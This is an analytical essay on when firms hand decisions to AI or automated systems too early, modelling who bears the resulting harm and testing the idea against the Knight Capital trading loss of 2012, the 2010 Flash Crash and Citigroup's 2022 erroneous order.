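# Premature delegation to AI: when competition corrects it and when others bear the harm

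## What is premature delegation to AI, and who bears its harm?

Premature delegation to AI occurs when a company or public body lets an AI system make decisions before it is reliable enough to make them. Firms that compete on cost and speed have reasons to hand decisions over early, and the people harmed by a bad decision are often not those who chose to automate it. The claim tested here is that competition corrects premature delegation only when the errors harm the firm that delegated, as happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated orders went wrong in 2012. A firm whose errors harm outsiders, a whole market or society can delegate too early and still prosper.

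Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competitive pressure could lead AI developers to spend too little on safety, partly because some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The same reasoning applies to a bank, hospital or insurer that buys and uses an AI system.

### Delegation and advice

A delegator is a firm or other body that lets an AI system make or carry out decisions without a human approving each one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegating also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. A system that only recommends refusing a loan has no such authority, because a loan officer still has to make the decision.

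*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that giving an AI permission to act can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences. Permission also removes a chance to review the action beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate reversibility by contrasting drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending one, deleting a database or executing a trade.

Advice and delegation are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the top level, the user is an "observer" who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene, which is plainly delegation. One level down, the user is an "approver" whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. The firm has then delegated everything the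 agent does not bring to the approver, and may have delegated the rest too if the approver clicks "yes" out of habit. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a related point using an older distinction from the economics of organizations between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control of the information on which the decision rests). A system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority even when managers formally make the decision.

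Courts and regulators have faced the same problem. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes how the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA as itself a decision, because lenders relied heavily on it and almost always refused applicants with poor scores. In British data-protection law, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended with full effect from February 2026, counts a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the UK's data-protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

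*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, along with a real ability to refuse. Where they lack these, the firm has in practice delegated to AI, whatever its written procedures are.

### When delegation is too early

Delegation is premature when the total expected harm from the AI's errors, to everyone affected, exceeds the gain from delegating now instead of waiting or keeping human approval. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. People make mistakes too, so only the harm that delegation adds counts. If a system makes errors as often as the clerks it replaced, and those errors have the same consequences, it adds no harm.

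Delegation is not premature just because it happens early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should time their adoption of a fast-improving technology, yields no general rule for moving faster or waiting longer. Early deployment makes sense when the system already earns a large surplus, when running it teaches the firm something valuable and when the firm can fit better models into it later. Waiting makes sense when the option to decide later is worth a lot and a pilot would produce little the firm could reuse. A firm could get all of these considerations right and still delegate prematurely, because they concern only its own position and the definition also counts harm to other people.

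### Who bears the harm

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves on disposal, and the fishermen downstream lose part of their catch. Because the factory's owner doesn't bear that loss, they dump more than they would if they also owned the fishery. Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Car buyers will pay for good brakes, which gives the manufacturer a reason to supply them. But bad brakes also endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say in the purchase.

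An AI system's error in delegated work can hurt four groups, and the harm to each group affects the delegator differently.

When a firm delegates to an AI system that misprices its goods or wastes its money, the firm's owners bear the loss without anything else having to happen.

Trading partners, such as customers, lenders and suppliers, deal with the delegator by choice and can stop. The delegator therefore loses business when it harms them, provided they find out. Askell and colleagues say this requires customers who know how safe the product is, care about its safety, and will pay less for a less safe one or go elsewhere. They doubt that buyers of AI often meet these conditions. A passenger cannot inspect aviation software, and complex machine-learning models are at least as hard for outsiders to judge.

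Identifiable outsiders have no dealings with the delegator, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They can sue if they know what happened, but Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that a person wrongly profiled by a system bears the harm and may never learn why.

A loss may be spread across the public, or everyone in a market, so that no single person has much at stake. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

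One error can reach several of these groups. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) gives the example of an AI tool that writes code with security holes. The software engineers who use the tool get worse software, but the people who suffer most are the users of that software, who never used the tool and have little recourse against its maker. Blame is hard to assign, because the engineers should perhaps have checked the code. Each user's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit even when the total is large, and the total may exceed what any one company or its insurer could pay. Kolt concludes, by reasoning about incentives, that organizations building AI bear "only a fraction" of the costs of the harm they may cause, but does not estimate the fraction.

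Some losses are transfers, in which one party gains what another loses. If an AI trading system sells a share worth $100 for $90, the firm's owners lose $10 and the buyer gains $10. The two together are no poorer, so the firm can have more reason than society to avoid such a loss, although real costs follow if the firm collapses or if distorted prices mislead other people. When a car crashes or a database disappears, by contrast, nobody gains what the victim loses. If a court then makes the delegator compensate the victim, the damages are a transfer too, which changes who bears the harm but not its size.

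### The condition for delegating

Let b be the yearly gain from delegating, p the yearly chance of a serious error, and H the total harm of such an error, leaving out transfers. Let s be the internalized share, meaning the fraction of H that the delegator ends up paying through its own losses, lost customers, damages or fines. The firm delegates if

b > s · p · H

and society gains only if

b > p · H.

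The two conditions coincide when s is 1. When s is smaller, the firm profits from delegating in a range of cases where society as a whole loses.

Suppose a system saves a firm $5 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of an error that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, twice the gain, so delegation is premature. But the firm's choice depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

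| Internalized share (s) | Harm the firm expects to pay per year | Yearly gain (b) | Does the firm delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| 50% | $5 million | $5 million | Indifferent |
| 20% | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |

If the firm expects to pay 20% of the harm, it expects to gain $3 million a year, while other people bear an expected $8 million of harm. The firm holds back only if it expects to pay more than b / (p · H) of the harm, which here is 50%. This threshold falls as H rises, so if H were $10 billion, it would be 5%.

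The arithmetic assumes that the firm receives the whole benefit. If customers share in it through lower prices, delegation is worth more to society than b suggests. The arithmetic also assumes that the firm knows p. A firm that believes the chance of error is 0.1% when it is really 1% will delegate even if it must pay for all the harm. Finally, s cannot exceed the share of the harm that the firm is able to pay. A firm with $200 million in assets and insurance can pay at most a fifth of a $1 billion harm, whatever a court orders, so lawyers would call it judgment-proof.

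A firm can influence both p and H. Darapaneni and colleagues treat expected harm as the product of four factors: the chance of failure, the value exposed to it, the authority the system holds, and how far the failure spreads before someone notices. They offer this as a way of thinking and have not calibrated it. It shows how a firm can cut expected harm without a better model, for instance by letting a customer-service agent draft refunds but not issue them. A delegation that is premature when the system has full authority may therefore be sound when its authority is limited.

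The closest formal counterpart to the condition is Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Each sector of an economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A planner adopts the new technology in a sector once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster currently seems, how soon it would arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the damage. A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the share of the damage it bears itself. That share corresponds to s, and because it is below 1, the firm adopts earlier than the planner would.

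Two further results help define when adoption is premature. Time without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so the same adoption can be premature this year and right later. And when potential damages are large and grow with the technology's power, faster progress generally calls for slower adoption. In the paper's numerical example, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, and almost 60 if the technology improves faster. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including a 20% chance of disaster and damages of one to five times a sector's output, so they should not be taken as a timetable.

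A firm can be cautious about deploying AI and still deploy too much. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms whose AI systems attackers may compromise. In the model, a firm limits deployment because it fears the losses it would bear itself. When part of the damage spreads to customers, partners and infrastructure, the firm's chosen level of deployment is at or above what would be best for society.

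### How competition might correct the mistake

The market corrects premature delegation only if a firm that delegates too much to AI takes a loss, then cuts back or goes out of business, and other firms learn from what happened.

The loss occurs only if the error happens, someone notices it, and the cost reaches the delegator. When errors are rare, this can take a long time. In the worked example, the firm has about a 90% chance of running the system for ten years without a serious error, and during that time its managers would see only the $5 million.

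A firm can retreat from delegating to AI only if its managers trace the loss to the delegation and still have the staff and procedures to take the decisions back. If the firm fails instead, its customers need a better rival to switch to, so some rivals must have delegated less.

Firms can learn from another firm's premature delegation only if they can see both the loss and its cause. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews models in which anyone facing an irreversible choice can wait and watch what others do. Because they can learn from those who move early, they may wait too long, which is the opposite of premature delegation. An advantage to moving first would weaken this incentive to wait. And if most of the harm has fallen on outsiders, the early delegator looks successful, so firms that learn from it will learn to delegate early too.

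The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the market failure in similar terms. Private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the harm to the victims is not included in the cost of developing the product. Each property blocks the first step of self-correction. When harm is diffuse, no single victim has enough reason to pursue the firm; when it is delayed, it arrives after the firm has profited; and when it can't be traced, nobody knows whom to pursue.

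Bengio and colleagues write only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between private incentives and the best level of protection, and they don't estimate its size. They are also unsure how far the law corrects it. Victims can already sue under existing law, but responsibility for an AI error may be spread over the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the firm that deployed it and the user, and much of the information needed to assign responsibility is not public.

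## How much of its own error did Knight Capital pay for?

Knight Capital looks like a clear case of a firm paying for its own automated mistake. Its trading software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, and the company merged with a rival eleven months later. Most of that money went to other traders, so Knight may well have lost more than society did. That would make the case an unusually favourable example of market self-correction.

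### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. It accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, gives the fullest account of the error in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

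The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg afterwards.

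From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

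Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

### What carries over to AI

SMARS was an order router that followed fixed rules written by Knight's programmers and learned nothing from data. But Knight had delegated to it in the sense that matters here, because it sent orders without a person approving each one, which would have been impossible at nearly 1,500 trades a second.

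The old function, the reused flag and the relocated counter each did roughly what someone had once intended, but together they caused the damage. A company that connects an AI agent to old software, with permissions that nobody has reviewed for years, risks the same kind of accident. And when a system acts faster than its supervisors can understand it, their attempts to fix a problem can make it worse.

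Knight's failure was easier to learn from than most AI failures would be. Investigators traced the loss to a particular server and a missing counter, an explanation any programmer could understand, so other firms could see exactly what to check. The cause of a bad decision by a large machine-learning model is usually much harder to find.

The router itself had presumably been worth using for years, so if Knight delegated prematurely, it did so by letting the new code trade on 1 August without another check. Knight was under some competitive pressure to be ready. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on 3 July, and Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, warned that the programme could draw market share away from Knight. But the SEC's findings concern missing procedures, not haste, and a second technician could have checked the eighth server without delaying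 the launch, so Knight gained very little by skipping that check.

### Who paid

Knight put its trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with the related legal and professional costs. That was equal to about a third of the $1.46 billion of shareholders' equity (its assets minus its debts) it had at the end of 2011. A firm can survive such a loss on paper, but Knight nearly failed because the people it dealt with began to leave. In the notice announcing its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a loss of confidence among customers and counterparties, and a liquidity crisis that could have stopped it operating.

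Six investors, including the brokerage TD Ameritrade and the rival market maker Getco, put $400 million into Knight on 6 August. In return they received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or $1.50 a share. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that this amounted to 73% of the company, and that Knight's shares had lost three-quarters of their value in the two days after the error.

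The existing shareholders therefore lost more than the trading loss the software caused. Shares held by outside investors were worth $838.8 million at the end of June. A loss of three-quarters of that is about $630 million, although the price on the eve of the error may have been different. Part of the shareholders' extra loss was what they paid the rescuers to prevent greater harm. Knight's shares closed at $2.64 on 17 October, so the rescuers' stake, if fully converted, was worth about $705 million, some $300 million more than they had paid. The rescuers had taken a real risk, since Knight might have failed anyway, but they did not bear the harm of the error.

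Taxpayers shared the loss too, at least at first. For 2012, Knight recorded a tax benefit of about $190 million on its total pre-tax loss of $536.7 million, or roughly 35 cents per dollar lost. At that rate, the August error reduced its tax by around $165 million, if Knight had enough past or future profit to use the deduction. Traders who gained from the error would have owed tax on their gains, so the Treasury may have recovered much of that money.

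Knight said that the error had not harmed its clients, according to MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012), but customers still traded less through the firm for a while. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% in August from the month before. Some of the largest customers had reasons to stay. The brokerage Stifel Nicolaus, which helped rescue Knight, had sent it 38% of its market orders in New York-listed shares in the previous quarter, according to Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor*. Knight reported that volumes in its electronic execution business were substantially back to normal by the end of September.

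Managers also kept their jobs, at least at first. Chief executive Tom Joyce said the new investors supported him and his team, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*.

Knight agreed to merge with Getco in December 2012, and the two firms combined on 1 July 2013. That October, the SEC announced a $12 million penalty. This was under 3% of the trading loss, and it fell on a company in which Getco's owners and the rescuers now held large stakes. It added little punishment for the people who owned Knight on 1 August 2012, who had already lost most of their money.

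### Most of the loss was someone else's gain

Knight's loss was largely a transfer to the people it traded with. Wagner gives the example of Wizzard Software, whose shares closed at $3.50 on 31 July and rose above $14 the next morning. If Knight bought a share for $14 and later sold it for $4, it lost $10, and whoever sold it to Knight received about $10 more than the share was worth. Much of Knight's $457.6 million must have gone either to people who traded with the router that morning or to those who later bought the unwanted shares from Knight at a good price.

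According to the SEC's order, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume in 75 stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The SEC found that some other market participants got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

The order gives no figure for these gains and losses, so any estimate of the net cost to society is a guess. Legal and professional costs came to about $10 million. Knight spent another $40.5 million on fees and costs for the rescue, at least some of which paid for work that would otherwise have been unnecessary. Other firms' staff spent time dealing with the aftermath. People may also have made bad decisions because of wrong prices, but only 154 stocks were mispriced, and only for 45 minutes. Together, these costs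 seem very unlikely to have reached $457.6 million.

Suppose the real costs were $100 million. A firm weighing the risk of such an error beforehand would count a loss more than four times as large as the harm to society. In the condition for delegating, the internalized share would already be at its maximum of 1, and the excess loss would give the firm a further reason for caution, so we would expect it to be too careful, if anything.

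One objection to treating Knight's error as harmless to outsiders is that some outsiders lost money to others. An investor who paid $14 for Wizzard that morning lost money whether the seller was Knight or a stranger, and Knight owed that investor nothing. Other traders' gains offset these losses, but the people who lost money did not choose to take part in Knight's software launch.

The second objection, which seems more serious to an economist, is that expected harm includes what could have happened as well as what did. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. At that rate it would have used up its equity in under two and a half hours, and its creditors and trading partners would have had to absorb any further losses. It handled 29% of individual investors' trading in US shares in early 2012, so a sudden failure would have disrupted many people who had never heard of it. It was partly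 luck that the error stopped while Knight could still pay, so a fair estimate of the harm it risked would be higher than the harm it caused.

### Knight paid because the rules made it pay

Knight's share of the loss depended on the exchanges, which can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. If they had cancelled all of Knight's trades, the firm would have recovered most of its money and the people who had traded with it would have lost their gains.

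Knight could not avoid its losses by having its trades cancelled, because the SEC had tightened the rules on cancellation after the Flash Crash of 2010. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that exchanges could cancel a trade only if its price differed from a reference price by at least 10% for shares priced at $25 or less, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said after Knight's losses that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" and that the firm needed to bear them itself.

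In August 2013, a year after Knight's error, an upgrade to a Goldman Sachs system sent a flood of mispriced options orders to American exchanges. Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) cites an unnamed source as saying that two of the exchanges cancelled about 80% of the erroneous contracts. Themis Trading, a brokerage that often criticised high-speed trading, contrasted this with Knight's treatment and thought Goldman might have lost more than Knight if its trades had stood. This need not have been favouritism, since options and shares had different rules. But the two firms made similar mistakes, and how much of the loss each had to bear depended largely on which rules applied.

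### The prospect of ruin did not make Knight careful

Knight had about as strong a financial reason to avoid this error as a firm can have. It also had a legal duty to guard against such errors under a rule the SEC adopted in 2010, with a first compliance date of July 2011. The rule required brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls that would block erroneous orders and orders exceeding preset limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under it.

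From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Staff could watch the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

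Knight had also made an earlier error, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight bore the whole loss and its managers knew the cause, so the firm was well placed to learn from it. The managers restricted the hours of the system involved, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist, but they did not ask whether their other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted narrowly, with changes designed to stop the same problem from happening again. The loss was about 4% of Knight's pre-tax earnings for 2011, which may explain why nobody felt the need to do more.

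The evidence suggests that Knight's managers were more likely unaware of the danger than knowingly gambling on it. When the chief executive signed the annual certificate required by the SEC's rule in March 2012, he and the eight senior employees who had reported to him all believed that Knight complied. An earlier internal review had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight underestimated the chance of an error, and having to bear the loss does not correct such an underestimate before the error happens.

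Fear of losses may still have led other market makers to avoid similar disasters, since careful firms leave no enforcement orders. Knight itself was careful in places. Other groups in the company had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had a system that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a limit. Knight knew how to build the protection it needed but had not put it on SMARS, and because such disasters are rare, it had few occasions to notice the gap.

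### When the market bears more of the harm

Knight was on one side of more than half of the trades in the 37 stocks that moved most, which is roughly why it bore so much of the cost of the price swings it caused. A firm whose orders move prices pays only on its own trades. If most of the trading at distorted prices is between other people, they take most of the gains and losses. The firm's share of trading is only a crude measure of how much of the cost it bears, but it helps explain why firms responsible for other errors learn much less from them.

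The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is an extreme example. American share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and then recovered almost completely in 90 seconds, according to InvestmentNews' *Flash crash exposed vulnerabilities in U.S. stock trading system, SEC's chairman says*. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the summary of the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. A mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. It used an algorithm set to account for 9% of trading volume. The algorithm's selling raised the volume, which made it sell faster.

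People disagree about how much blame the algorithm deserves. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Investors were already nervous about Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, said that the orders were a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed, and 1.3% over the whole day.

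CME cited that number in the seller's defence. It also shows that the seller would have borne little of the harm even if its algorithm did set off the crash, because more than nine-tenths of the futures trading during the sale was between other parties, and the disruption then spread to individual shares. The seller presumably got a poor price for part of its hedge, but the algorithm had done as instructed, and if CME was right, the seller had committed no violation that a regulator could fine.

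Individual investors did worse. Many had placed stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. According to Themis Trading's summary of a speech by Schapiro in September 2010, $2 billion of stop-loss orders were triggered in half an hour, and investors lost about $200 million if they sold for a tenth less than they should have. Those losses were also transfers, since the buyers got the shares cheaply, and exchanges reversed some of them by cancelling more than 20,000 trades. The lasting harm may have been to confidence. Schapiro reported that money had flowed out of stock mutual funds every week since the crash, although the bad economic news that Chilton mentioned could account for some of that.

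Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 falls between these cases. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader at the bank's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the order multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed the number the trader expected.

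A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

So a person approved this trade twice. Automatic blocks that no trader could override limited the damage by stopping $248 billion of the order, and further controls suspended many of the individual sales. The trading algorithm had also scheduled the selling over the whole day, and had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake after 14 minutes and cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. The FCA wrote that the sales "coincided" with the fall, and did not estimate what other investors lost.

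| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted trades | About $6.65 billion of positions | $1.4 billion of sales |
| Firm's trading loss | $457.6 million | $48 million |
| Market movement | More than 10% in 37 stocks | Just over 4% in a European index |
| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million (close to $80 million) |
| Fines compared with trading loss | About 3% | About 160% |

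Anyone who sold European shares in those few minutes probably got a lower price than they would have otherwise. The buyers benefited, so this was again largely a transfer, but much of it was between people who had nothing to do with Citigroup. The bank's own loss was small for a company of its size, and regulators imposed most of the cost it eventually paid.

The FCA based its fine on £480.8 million, the revenue since 2013 of the Citigroup desks that used the faulty system. It took 15% of that for the seriousness of the breach, cut the result by 45% after weighing aggravating and mitigating factors, and then gave a 30% discount for settling, which left £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, imposed the other £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). Neither fine was an attempt to charge Citigroup for the harm to outsiders, and none of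 the money was compensation for investors who had sold at the wrong moment.

### Did the industry learn?

There are some signs that other firms learned from Knight's error. Schapiro said that Knight had an "outsized impact" and that trading firms were asking themselves what they would do in the same position. At an SEC meeting soon afterwards, the industry proposed "kill switches" that would let exchanges cut off a malfunctioning firm. Regulators had also learned from the Flash Crash. In a statement reproduced in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said that new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far, had helped limit the effects of Knight's error.

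Citigroup's systems in 2022 were also much better than Knight's had been. They blocked or suspended about 94% of a far larger mistaken order, and the bank lost about a tenth as much as Knight did.

But Citigroup's London desk lacked the control that would have stopped the whole order, an absolute limit on the total value of a basket of shares. The bank's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, nine months after Knight's disaster, though the FCA doesn't say why New York introduced it. Citigroup did not extend the limit to London in the following nine years. Knight's groups had likewise failed to copy one another's precautions. If a bank can take nine years to extend a useful safeguard from one of its desks to another, rivals seem unlikely to adopt it quickly after each other's accidents.

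Citigroup had plenty of other reasons to improve its trading controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised them since 2018, and the firm's own auditors had found weaknesses. In May 2018 a mishandled order pushed up the price of a share and cost the firm $2.7 million. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the price move at which one control suspended trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed that decision until after the error of May 2022. Within two weeks of that error, Citigroup had restored the 5% setting and added the missing limit in London, which suggests that neither change was difficult.

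A few famous errors can't show whether mistakes became rarer. That would require counting all erroneous orders, including small ones, and adjusting for the enormous growth in automated trading. Competition alone also can't explain Citigroup's better controls, because British and European rules required many of them by then.

Knight's loss also did not lead firms to delegate less. A few months after the error nearly destroyed the company, Knight said in its annual report that market makers were continuing to automate more of their operations to give clients better and faster trades. That may have been the right choice, since a second look at one server would have prevented the disaster and taken little effort. Knight's competitors had reason to copy its automation, and they could add the missing check themselves if they remembered to.

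## When do a firm's own losses correct premature delegation?

Competition could correct premature delegation even if no manager ever learned from a mistake. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms rarely know enough to maximise their profits, but that those which happen to make a profit survive and those which make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist can predict which road will still have travellers on it. Similarly, if handing a certain decision to AI loses money, the firms that do it should shrink and lose customers to firms that still use people, whatever either group believed about AI.

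Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise profit. Blume and Easley (2007), who quote him in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe two ways losses can push a firm out of business. The firm may use up its retained earnings, or investors may refuse to give it more money.

If Friedman was right, most surviving firms would have made choices that satisfied b > s · p · H, even if none of them had calculated it. Competition therefore has the best chance of correcting premature delegation when s is 1.

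Even then, competition can fail to remove firms that delegate too early. Alchian compared business to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If every bank delegates too early, the least reckless bank wins, and it may still be reckless. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximising rivals by doing something that costs it money but costs them more. A large firm that automated too early and cut its prices might do this without meaning to. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because the profitability of each way of doing business depends on prices, which change as firms grow and shrink.

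### Which errors a firm can learn from

Firms can also learn from their losses, but Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best choice. To tell whether a trial succeeded, a firm must compare it with what another choice would have produced, and it can't do this when conditions keep changing. This is a particular problem with AI because a firm that has had a good year with one model may replace it with a newer one that has different faults, so that year's results are weaker evidence of future performance than they seem.

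A firm's own losses are most likely to correct premature delegation when the errors are frequent, quickly visible, traceable to the AI and survivable. An AI system that sets prices in an online shop does well on all four, because the shop makes thousands of sales a week and can compare its margins with last month's. A system that approves business loans does worse, since a bad loan may take years to default and a recession could explain the default just as well. An AI agent with permission to delete a company's backups might work correctly for years and then make a single error that destroys the company. Only the company's rivals could then learn from the error, and if the loss exceeds the company's assets, its creditors bear some of it.

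How often errors occur matters most. The table compares the system from the earlier worked example with one that makes smaller errors more often. Both save a firm $5 million a year, and this time the firm pays for every error in full.

| | Rare, large errors | Frequent, small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1% a year | 1% a trading day |
| Loss from each error | $1 billion | $4 million |
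| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of no error in the first year (250 trading days) | 99% | About 8% |
| Chance of no error in ten years | About 90% | Practically zero |

The firm can expect to be $5 million worse off by the end of the first year if errors are frequent, and its managers will have had two or three chances to find out why. If errors are rare, it has a 90% chance of being $50 million ahead of a careful rival after ten years.

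Suppose 100 firms use the system with rare errors, and each is large enough to survive a disaster. Over ten years they together save $5 billion and lose $10 billion to about ten disasters. The group is $5 billion worse off, but about 90 of the firms are each $50 million better off. Those 90 can cut prices, expand or buy careful competitors, whose caution will look wasteful.

Anyone who looked only at the 90 might think they were good at managing AI. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Borel to show how easily people mistake luck for skill. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Alchian argued that we can't infer anything from a firm's long survival until we know how many firms started and what risks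 they took.

The lucky firms don't learn much about their own risk either. A firm with a 1% yearly chance of disaster will go ten years without one about 90% of the time, and a firm with a 0.1% chance will do so about 99% of the time. After ten years without a disaster, a manager can hardly tell which risk the firm faces, yet delegation is a good idea only if the chance is 0.1%, when the expected loss is $1 million a year against a saving of $5 million.

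An industry could learn much faster than a single firm. In ten years, 100 firms accumulate 1,000 years of experience, in which we would expect ten disasters at the higher rate and one at the lower. But firms may not disclose their failures, and if they all use the same model, their errors may happen at the same time. A long period without reported disasters would therefore be weaker evidence about the risk than 1,000 independent years would be.

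Firms can also test an AI system on thousands of cases before relying on it, which is harder to do with a new employee. Engineers can then see an error every week that would be rare in use. Testing works less well when the danger comes from what surrounds the system. At Knight Capital, testing the new code alone would not have revealed the old function on the eighth server.

### Do people who misjudge risk lose their money?

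Financial economists have argued for decades about a similar question, which is whether investors who misjudge risk eventually lose their money to those who judge it correctly. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which they may not. In the model, two assets pay the same dividend, but one has a fixed price and the other's price depends on what investors think of it. Some investors, called noise traders, misjudge what that price will be. The rest judge it correctly, but they avoid betting heavily against the noise traders because the noise traders' opinions may become even more extreme before they return to normal.

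The noise traders' changes of mood therefore make the second asset risky, and its price has to be low enough to reward people for holding it. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of it and collect more of that reward, so on average they can earn more than the investors who understand the market. Pessimistic noise traders can't, because they hold too little of the asset, nor can very optimistic ones, because they bid its price up too far.

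If new investors copy whichever strategy has recently earned more, noise traders can persist, and in some versions of the model they take over almost the whole market. If new investors also consider the risk, noise traders dwindle to almost nothing. De Long and colleagues thought that many people do copy returns, because they attribute high returns to skill. Businesses seem likely to do the same with AI, because a competitor's lower costs are easier to see than a 1% yearly chance of disaster.

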